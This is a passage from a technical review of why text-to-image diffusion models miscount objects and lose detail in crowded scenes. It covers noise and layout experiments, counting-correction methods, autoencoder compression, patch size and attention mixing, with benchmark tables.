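If a generator drew each region independently, with the right average number of objects, its scores would rise as the number of objects grew, because random errors would partly cancel. It would draw exactly 100 objects in only 4% of pictures but would usually be within about ten. The real scores fall steeply, even in the range up to 50 objects, where the human check supports the detectors. Independence with the right average therefore cannot explain the decline.

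The collision model fits better, but only with 15 regions, which seems very few for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Assuming that the generator ignores the requested number fits about as well. The collision model also cannot explain images with too many objects, objects of the wrong category or a learned preference for scenes of a certain size.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, give another reason to doubt that collisions are the main cause. They had people count the objects in pictures from five open models without seeing the prompts. For requests of 12 to 30 objects, the median count for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stayed between 4.5 and 8.5. FLUX.1 dev drew only one or two objects when asked for 30. Under the collision model, asking for more objects never reduces the average number visible.

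### More data and larger models

Zhao and colleagues tested whether larger models and more training data would fix counting errors. They made training pictures by pasting 1 to 50 copies of a line drawing onto a grey background at random, non-overlapping positions. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion) and FLUX.1 dev (12 billion) on 1,000 to 500,000 of these pictures. The test prompts asked for rabbits, which never appeared in training.

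Training on 1,000 pictures reduced FLUX's average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3, but with 500,000 pictures the error was still 4.5. Exact accuracy stayed below 23% for every dataset size, even on training prompts, and larger models were not consistently better. After training on 5,000 pictures, FLUX drew the right number 78% of the time for up to ten objects, but 4% of the time for more than 30.

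Zhao and colleagues conclude that the limit is inherent in diffusion models, but their evidence supports only a narrower claim. They trained only a small add-on to each model's weights, for 10,000 steps of 64 pictures each, which is little more than one pass through the largest dataset. Jeong and colleagues showed that a U-Net can learn counts up to ten with enough data and full training, though neither experiment settles whether the same approach would work for 50.

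In a variant especially relevant to factorisation, Zhao and colleagues made pictures in which the objects filled a seven-by-seven grid in order, starting at the top left. As in MOSAIC's grid, the requested number fixed the content of every cell, so each cell could be filled without reference to the others. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 36% for FLUX, 41% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 53% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. For each model, at least 85% of the pictures had a count within two of the right number.

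Missing dependencies between cells cannot explain the errors that remained. The models probably failed to distinguish clearly between numbers such as 37 and 38. MOSAIC's counts were nearly perfect with a grid, but they went up only to ten.

Another test supports this reading. Zhao and colleagues used FLUX as a classifier, much as Gaudi and colleagues did with coloured digits, to find which number in the prompt best fitted a picture. The fine-tuned model ranked the true number first among 50 candidates for 3.3% of pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. Before fine-tuning, the model mostly distinguished pictures with few objects from those with many.

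### The starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise should determine where the objects go, and the prompt should determine how many there are. To test this, Zhao and colleagues combined each of 100 starting noises with 3,000 prompts, using FLUX after it was trained on 5,000 pictures.

With the same starting noise, objects appeared in nearly the same places whatever the prompt. Many noises also tended to produce a particular number of objects, such as 23 for one noise and 40 for another when the prompts asked for 30 to 50. A model trained on 100,000 pictures showed the same tendencies.

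A factorised generator would make somewhat similar counting errors. If the presence of an object in each region depended only on the prompt and that region's own patch of noise, the total would vary with the noise. A higher number in the prompt should still raise every region's chance of holding an object, so a weak response to the number is a separate fault.

Yue and Vance measured that response in models that hadn't been fine-tuned on counts. They kept the noise fixed, changed the number and recorded how often the larger request produced more objects, leaving out ties. If the number had no effect, the score would be 50%. If the output followed the number loosely, with typical errors of 30% to 45%, the score would be 72% to 80% for requests of 12 to 25. All the figures below are percentages based on people's counts of 16 types of object.

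| Model | Larger request gives more, 2–8 objects | Larger request gives more, 12–25 objects | Exactly right, 12–30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 90 | 47 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80 | 57 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 89 | 65 | 3 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89 | 73 | 13 |
| Qwen-Image | 99 | 78 | 21 |

When a prompt asks for a small number of objects, the number every model draws tracks the number requested. For requests between 12 and 25, FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image still track the number loosely, but FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium no longer do so reliably. NumBench's score can fail to reflect this difference, as the generator that always draws 15 objects shows.

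The experiments also qualify Zhao and colleagues' account of the noise. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing a large number in the prompt kept the overall layout but changed the count about as much as new starting noise did, and in no consistent direction. Yue and Vance then redrew only the noise's fine details, those smaller than an eighth of the image. This preserved the layout about as well as changing the number did, and changed the count two thirds as much. In this model, the coarse noise fixes the composition but not the number of objects. Fine-tuning may have strengthened the link between noise and number in Zhao and colleagues' model.

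The requested number reaches the denoiser. A simple statistical model could put large numbers in the right order from CLIP's summary of the prompt 89% of the time. The image also has enough room for many objects. When Yue and Vance fine-tuned the model on crowded pictures with shuffled number labels, it drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25. The model could draw that many objects, but it didn't reliably link a large number word to how many it drew.

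### Putting the count into the noise

Both teams got much better counts by giving the generator a layout instead of relying on the number word. Yue and Vance made a grid from copies of the object, covered it with heavy noise and let Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium finish the picture. People found the right number in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when the model had only the prompt. Describing the grid in words, such as "twelve Xs arranged in three rows of four", did not help, and a detector found the right number in at most 7% of those pictures.

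The planted layout also had more effect than a conflicting number in the prompt. In tests on three models, 50% to 64% of pictures had the planted number of objects, after allowing for chance, and at most 3.5% had the number in the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy works similarly. A program chooses one box for each requested object and changes the starting noise inside the boxes, and FLUX learns from pictures that match such noise. The most accurate version multiplies the noise in each box by 0.1. It raised exact accuracy on the line drawings from 20.0% to 85.3%, and from 3.8% to 75.0% for more than 30 objects. Listing every object separately in the prompt reached 25.8%.

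The stronger changes made the objects look less natural. A gentler version, which adds a smooth bump to the noise at each position, caused no noticeable loss of quality but reached only 39.2% accuracy. It worked better on realistic scenes with two to six objects, raising accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%. On line drawings with up to 100 objects, the strong version was right 53.8% of the time overall and 11.5% of the time for 90 to 100 objects.

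In these methods, the program rather than the image model sets the number and positions of the objects, so the layout serves the same purpose as the shared plan in masked diffusion.

### Correcting the count during generation

Other methods leave the choice of positions to the generator and try to correct its count. Sepehri, Mehradfar and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, use a detector to count the objects in a half-finished picture. Suppose the prompt asks for eight cows and the detector finds six. The method starts again from the same noise and pushes the early steps away from "six cows":

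steered prediction = prediction for "eight" + γ × (prediction for "eight" − prediction for "six")

The method doubles γ and tries once more if the new count is still too low, and halves γ if the count has become too high. A simpler version skips the counting and only pushes away from a version of the prompt that has no number. The table gives the percentage of pictures with the right count for 648 prompts asking for two to ten objects.

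| Model | No correction | Without counting | With counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 46.5 | 58.5 | 62.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 44.8 | 52.9 | 65.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 26.5 | 31.8 | 45.5 |

For FLUX.1 dev, three quarters of the gain came without counting, so the model already responded to the requested number, but too weakly. Steering can only amplify such a response. Yue and Vance tried a similar amplification on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the model still did not follow requests for 12 and 25 objects. Such methods will probably stop working at counts where the generator no longer responds to the requested number. Accuracy already fell as the count rose within the tested range.

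CountGen, one of the two counting methods in NumBench, changes the layout instead. It uses Stable Diffusion XL's internal features to detect a wrong count, and a separately trained network then rearranges the objects. CountGen got 41.7% of the same prompts right, slightly fewer than *ATHENA*'s method on the same model. According to Sepehri and colleagues, CountGen doesn't support more than nine objects, so its NumBench scores for higher numbers are hard to interpret.

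Several methods try to correct the number of objects using the error measured by a counting network or detector. Counting Guidance uses this error to correct every denoising step. *D2D* (2025) uses it to optimise the starting noise, and reports gains of up to 13.7% on prompts for small numbers of objects. *Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) repeatedly generates an image, counts the objects and adjusts the text input. Sepehri and colleagues argue that late corrections have limited effect because the layout is already fixed.

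CountCluster acts earlier, forcing the first attention maps to form one cluster per requested object, but it works less well when objects overlap. *Mitigating Noise-Induced Layout Priors for Object Counting in Diffusion Models* changes both the starting noise and early attention.

Improving the text encoder can help image generators draw small numbers of objects correctly. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) trained a version of CLIP to recognise counts and used it in an image generator, which then drew the right number 1.5 to 2 times as often. The training data contained far fewer images with more than six objects than images with two to six.

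### Separating the objects

*Be Yourself* (Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) limits dependencies rather than restoring them. It reports that similar objects interfere with each other through attention. For example, the image tokens for a kitten and a puppy produce similar queries, so the network mixes their features, and the animals may merge or one may disappear.

Their method, Bounded Attention, needs a box for each object. It blocks attention between image tokens in different boxes, and between each box and the words for other objects, by adding −∞ to the score before the exponential:

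weight ∝ exp(q · k / √d + mask), where mask = −∞ for another object and 0 otherwise

The weight for another object is then exactly zero. In the early steps, the method also adjusts the latent so that each object's attention stays within its box. With Stable Diffusion, the method raised recall (the share of requested objects that appear) from 0.78 to 0.88 on the counting prompts of DrawBench, an older benchmark. Precision, which falls when extra objects appear, rose from 0.74 to 0.83.

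Counting improved even though the method removed a direct connection between objects. The boxes already determine the number of objects, as the location labels do in Bradley's local models.

Dahary and colleagues report that results also depend on how well the boxes match the starting noise. *Be Decisive* (Dahary, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to a conflict between the imposed layout and the one the noise has already set. *ABACUS* (2026) reports that layout planners often leave out objects or produce rigid arrangements at higher counts. It instead trains a single model to generate images, count the objects in them and check the results.

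Giving a generator a correct layout does not guarantee a correct count. Yue and Vance gave grids of 12 to 30 boxes to GLIGEN and InstanceAssemble, two generators trained to follow boxes. GLIGEN drew the right number of objects in 46% of its pictures and InstanceAssemble in 68%.

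## Why detail fades when a scene holds many objects

Faces, hands, lettering and fine texture get worse in crowded scenes, even when the number of objects is right. *i1* (2026), which describes an open text-to-image model, lists poor faces and malformed hands on small figures in groups among the model's failures. Much of this detail is lost because each object gets so little of the picture. This is a different problem from miscounting, but the two overlap when objects are so small that they vanish, or so alike that the network merges them.

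### How much of the picture each object gets

Eightfold compression along each side turns a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 128 by 128 latent cells. A diffusion transformer usually groups these cells into two-by-two patches, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 image tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. Jiang and colleagues describe this as typical of large latent models.

If fifty equal objects fill the picture, each gets about 82 tokens, covering a square about 145 pixels wide. If the objects are people and a face covers a tenth of each, the face gets about 8 tokens, or 46 by 46 pixels. In a portrait of one person, the same face would get 410 tokens. FLUX.1's latent has 16 numbers per cell, so it encodes the small face's roughly 6,300 pixel values in about 520 numbers.

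When a scene holds fifty objects, each can be 145 pixels wide, which is still easy to recognise. The size of the canvas therefore limits how detailed the objects are more than how many there can be, although Wadhwa and colleagues treat the number of usable regions as a limit on counts.

### What compression removes

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* made the original case for latent diffusion, arguing that mild compression removes only imperceptible detail. A simple test of this claim is to encode a real photograph and immediately decode it, without denoising. Any damage then comes from the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together).

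*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on photographs and documents containing 17,700 faces and about 76,000 words. A face-recognition network scored each decoded face's similarity to the original (1 means identical), and another network transcribed each word. The table gives results by size in pixels. The second column, calculated from the published designs, is the number of pixel values that each latent number represents. The top row shows the loss from resizing alone.

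| Autoencoder | Pixel values per latent number | Faces 26–51 pixels | Faces 51–77 | Faces over 77 | Words with letters of 5–10 pixels | Letters 10–20 | Letters over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | – | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 12 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 48 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 31% | 76% | 96% |
| Sana | 96 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 15% | 48% | 93% |

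Compression alone therefore seriously damages small faces, and damages large ones much less. The 46-pixel face from the example is near the upper size limit of the smallest group. It might be preserved somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the face tests used pictures only 256 pixels wide, and small letters were preserved better on larger canvases.

A larger canvas preserves more detail because the same object covers more pixels. For letters about 2% to 3% as large as the picture, FLUX.1's autoencoder kept 51% of words readable at 256 pixels and 95% at 512. Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder kept 7% readable at 256 pixels and 63% at 512.

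Storing more numbers per cell also preserves detail. *FlexTok* (2025) trained one autoencoder design with 4, 8 and 16 numbers per cell (called channels), and the average squared error fell from 0.0043 to 0.0028 to 0.0013. Extra channels can also make up for a coarser grid. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) compared text recognition on dense documents before and after compression, where a score of 1 means no change. FLUX.1's eightfold autoencoder scored 0.955. A new sixteenfold one scored 0.924 with 64 channels and 0.962 with 128. At thirty-twofold compression, even 192 channels scored only 0.856.

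Among the sixteenfold autoencoders with 64 channels, scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.924, so how much detail survives depends on design and training as well as the number of channels.

Extra channels also give the generator more to learn. In *SpeeDiff* (2026), reconstruction kept improving from 16 to 128 channels, but 32 gave the best overall results. *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* (2025) found similar prompt-following between 32 and 96 channels and a small drop at 112, possibly because fine detail took up capacity that the model needed for the content of the scene. Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, describes compression, reconstruction quality and ease of learning as conflicting goals.

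### Whether compression also causes composition errors

If lost detail and composition errors had the same cause, generators trained on autoencoders that destroy small faces should also draw the wrong scenes. Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide a good test in *RoAR-VAE*, where they trained the same 0.8-billion-parameter generator design on the same pictures in several latent spaces. The table compares what each autoencoder preserves with its generator's automatic score on GenEval 2.

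| Autoencoder | Small words still readable | Similarity of small faces | GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTP | 0.1% | 0.10 | 50.3 |
| VA-VAE | 7.1% | 0.22 | 51.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 37.3% | 0.43 | 38.0 |
| FLUX.1 | 52.1% | 0.53 | 34.8 |
| FLUX.2 | 67.3% | 0.63 | 51.3 |
| RoAR-VAE | 69.0% | 0.65 | 51.8 |

How well an autoencoder preserves small words is almost unrelated to how well the generator composes scenes. VTP makes nearly all small words unreadable, yet the generator composed scenes about as well with it as with FLUX.2's autoencoder, which preserves two thirds of them. A latent that is easy to learn did help composition. When Yue and colleagues added a training objective that made a picture's meaning recoverable from a noisy latent, the GenEval 2 score rose from 33.7 to 51.1.

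The generators in this comparison worked at 256 pixels and trained for only 32,000 steps, so those using FLUX.1's latent might catch up with longer training. GenEval 2's prompts include at most seven of any object, so the result may not hold for a crowd of fifty.

Jiang and colleagues converted two latent models to pixel space, and their results point to the same conclusion. Without the autoencoder, FLUX.2 klein's score for rendering long texts rose from 0.546 to 0.663, while its GenEval score rose only from 0.803 to 0.810. Z-Image's text score was already high and fell slightly, from 0.933 to 0.925. The conversion also changed the patch size and the training images, so FLUX.2 klein's gain may not come entirely from removing the autoencoder.

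*GRACE* (2026) provides further evidence from video. It reports that with fewer tokens per frame, distant faces, text on signs and thin structures often break or disappear, while the overall scene and its motion stay intact.

### Objects smaller than a token

Patches also limit detail, because an object smaller than 16 pixels must share a token with its surroundings. Objects this small are normal in aerial photographs, which Jeong, You and Kim (2026) used in *TOGBench* to study small objects. They gave FLUX.1 dev an add-on that accepts a map of labelled boxes and used the model to recreate 500 real scenes containing 4,459 vehicles, ships and other objects. The median object was about 12 pixels across.

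They traced part of the trouble to the training objective. The boxes cover about 1.5% of the latent, and ordinary training averages the squared error over all locations, so the objects contribute little to the total even though they are harder to predict than the background. A face with 8 of 4,096 tokens has the same problem, since it accounts for only 0.2% of the locations. If a location inside a box counts W times as much as one outside, and the boxes cover a share f of the picture, their share of the total weight becomes

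Wf / (Wf + 1 − f)

With W = 3, this rises from 1.5% to 4.4%. Jeong, You and Kim also tried increasing the attention weights of the layout tokens, and increased them further for cells containing very small objects. They then used three detectors to find the objects. The middle column shows how much less often the detectors found generated objects than real ones. The overall score also covers position, type and size.

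| Method | Shortfall in objects found | Overall score (out of 100) | Relative time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36% | 72.2 | 1.0 |
| Double resolution | 32% | 75.4 | 4.9 |
| Stronger attention to the layout | 30% | 80.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted training | 19% | 81.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted training and stronger attention | 15% | 85.3 | 1.0 |

Doubling the resolution gives every object four times as many tokens, but it helped less than changing the training weights did. Much of the problem was therefore that the model had learned too little about small objects, not that the latent lacked the capacity to represent them.

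Small object size can also affect counts. The layout specified every object, so the generator did not have to determine the total, but many objects still failed to appear. *D2D* likewise found that counting errors fell as objects got larger and rose with the number requested. This doesn't show that size is the cause, because requesting more objects usually makes each one smaller.

Larger patches have a milder effect in ordinary pictures. Jiang and colleagues adapted a pixel-space model from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches, cutting the tokens from 4,096 to 1,024. GenEval scores stayed about the same, and most local flaws disappeared once the model had adapted in stages. At 64 pixels, both detail and scores got worse. However, GenEval's scenes have only a few objects. In the crowd of fifty, the face would get only two of the 1,024 tokens.

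### Attention among similar objects

Attention can blur the differences between objects even when each has enough tokens. In self-attention, where image tokens attend to one another, the weights for one token always add up to 1. Suppose there are n similar objects of equal size, and a token gives r times as much weight to a token in its own object as to one in another object. Ignoring the background, the share of its attention that goes to other objects is

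(n − 1) / (r + n − 1)

With r = 5, this share is 17% for two objects, 64% for ten and 91% for fifty. To keep it at 17% with fifty objects, r would have to be 245. The network can learn such sharp distinctions, for example by using each token's position, but they have to become sharper as the number of objects grows.

Measurements on real generators suggest that this problem appears even with only a few people in the picture. *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) reports the average attention response per token. With two people, the response was 0.117 to the other person and 0.104 to the background. With three, it was 0.136 to the other people and 0.100 to the background. In one of the paper's pictures, a pirate and another man merged into a single figure.

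Dahary and colleagues attributed such merging to the similar queries that similar objects produce. Later work found the same pattern. *FaR* (2025) describes mixing as a particular problem for subjects of the same kind, such as two dogs. *MIFO* (2025) observed it both among image tokens and between image and text tokens. The mixing between image and text tokens is what also disrupts attribute binding.

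Mixing is an extra dependency between objects rather than a missing one, though it can still cause a wrong count if two objects merge.

*MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025) measured how well generators reproduce particular people's faces as the number of people increases. Similarity fell for every model when the group grew from two people to five, from 65.3 to 38.0 for MH-OmniGen and from 31.8 to 24.9 for GPT-Image-1. Smaller faces probably explain some of this. But if five people fill a picture 1,024 pixels square and each face covers a tenth of a person's area, the faces are still about 145 pixels wide. An autoencoder as good as FLUX.1's preserves faces of that size well, so compression is unlikely to explain the whole drop in models with an autoencoder that good.

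An image of a group can also show the right number of people but repeat the same face. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) therefore measures the number of people and the number of distinct faces separately. A generator that can produce only a narrow range of faces would repeat them even if it drew each person independently, so repeated faces do not prove that attention has mixed them. If attention is responsible, faces within one picture should resemble each other more than faces in different pictures made from the same prompt.

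### Captions that mention only a few objects

Training captions seldom describe everyone in a crowd. According to *Lens* (2026), the captioning instruction for its 800 million training images asked for the "most salient objects" and "possibly" their number. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives average lengths of 21 tokens for short captions and 235 for long ones. Even a long caption of average length, divided evenly among fifty objects, would have fewer than five tokens for each.

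This should weaken the prompt's control over minor figures more than it blurs them. The denoiser trains on every part of the image, including faces the caption doesn't mention, so it can learn to draw a sharp face without a description. But few training captions specify details like a green scarf on the twentieth person, so it has little data for learning to follow such instructions. *Composing People Together* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about the prompt's content tended to fall as the number of people in a scene increased.

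Some developers now use fuller descriptions. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) describes each foreground object separately, with its attributes, actions and position. *Draw and Tell* (2026) trains generators to describe their own pictures, using texts that list every object with its number, colours and position.

### How to tell the causes apart

The easiest check is to encode and decode a real photograph of a similar crowd. If small faces come out blurred, the autoencoder is losing the detail, and no improvement to the denoiser can fully restore it. If they come out clear but generated faces are still malformed, the cause is something other than the autoencoder.

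The next step is to separate object size from object count, which usually change together. One set of prompts could ask for a single person at different distances, and another for different numbers of people, each the same size in pixels. If detail depends only on size, that points to compression, patches or too little training on small objects. If detail gets worse as people are added at a fixed size, that suggests a problem with attention or the prompt.

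One can further test attention's role by replacing similar objects with different ones, such as five dogs with a dog, a teapot, a bicycle, a lamp and a tree. If features then stop spreading between neighbouring objects, attention is the likely cause. Blocking attention between the objects is a stronger test because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

Unlike all of these, a missed dependency leaves each part sharp and plausible on its own, but the parts do not fit together, as with six well-formed fingers on one hand or mismatched earrings. Large hands are a better test than small ones, which compression can also garble. Such errors also occur without crowding, as in Aithal and colleagues' hand model. *PixelDiT* (2025) presents a model without an autoencoder that also struggles with hands, and attributes this to limited model size and too little good training data.

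### Larger canvases, redrawing and pixel-space models

FLUX.2 can produce pictures of up to four megapixels, according to Black Forest Labs (2025). If each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, such a picture has about 16,000 tokens, so each of fifty objects gets roughly 330 and each face 33. Quadrupling the number of tokens multiplies the comparisons between them by sixteen, which is why developers also look for ways to store more detail in each token. *DA-VAE* (2026), for instance, produces higher-resolution pictures with the same number of tokens.

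It takes less compute to redraw only the regions that need it. The method in *RefineAnything* (2026) finds the region, crops and enlarges it, generates a corrected version, then shrinks it and pastes it back with a softened edge. If the crop is 128 pixels wide and the model enlarges it to 1,024, the 46-pixel face grows to about 370 pixels and gets more than 500 tokens instead of 8. *RefineAnything* found that the autoencoder itself recovered more detail from an enlarged crop than from the same region within the full picture.

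Redrawing one face at a time can repair the face but would not normally correct the number of people. If the model redraws two faces separately and each crop shows only one of them, it cannot make them look at each other or match their lighting unless the crops include enough of the surroundings. *Composing People Together* found noisy, distorted textures after several rounds of edits to the whole picture.

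How well a finished picture can be restored depends on the restoration model. *Face2Scene* (2026) still has difficulty with small faces and text, and attributes this partly to Stable Diffusion 2.1, the older generator it builds on.

Pixel-space models avoid the smoothed texture, blurred edges and broken small text that *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) attributes to autoencoders. But *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that their pictures still have less fine detail than real photographs, whether the network predicts the clean image or the velocity. A small convolutional network, added after training and taught to make the output resemble real pictures, restored the missing detail statistics without changing the main model. The main model still determines the composition, because the added network only corrects texture.
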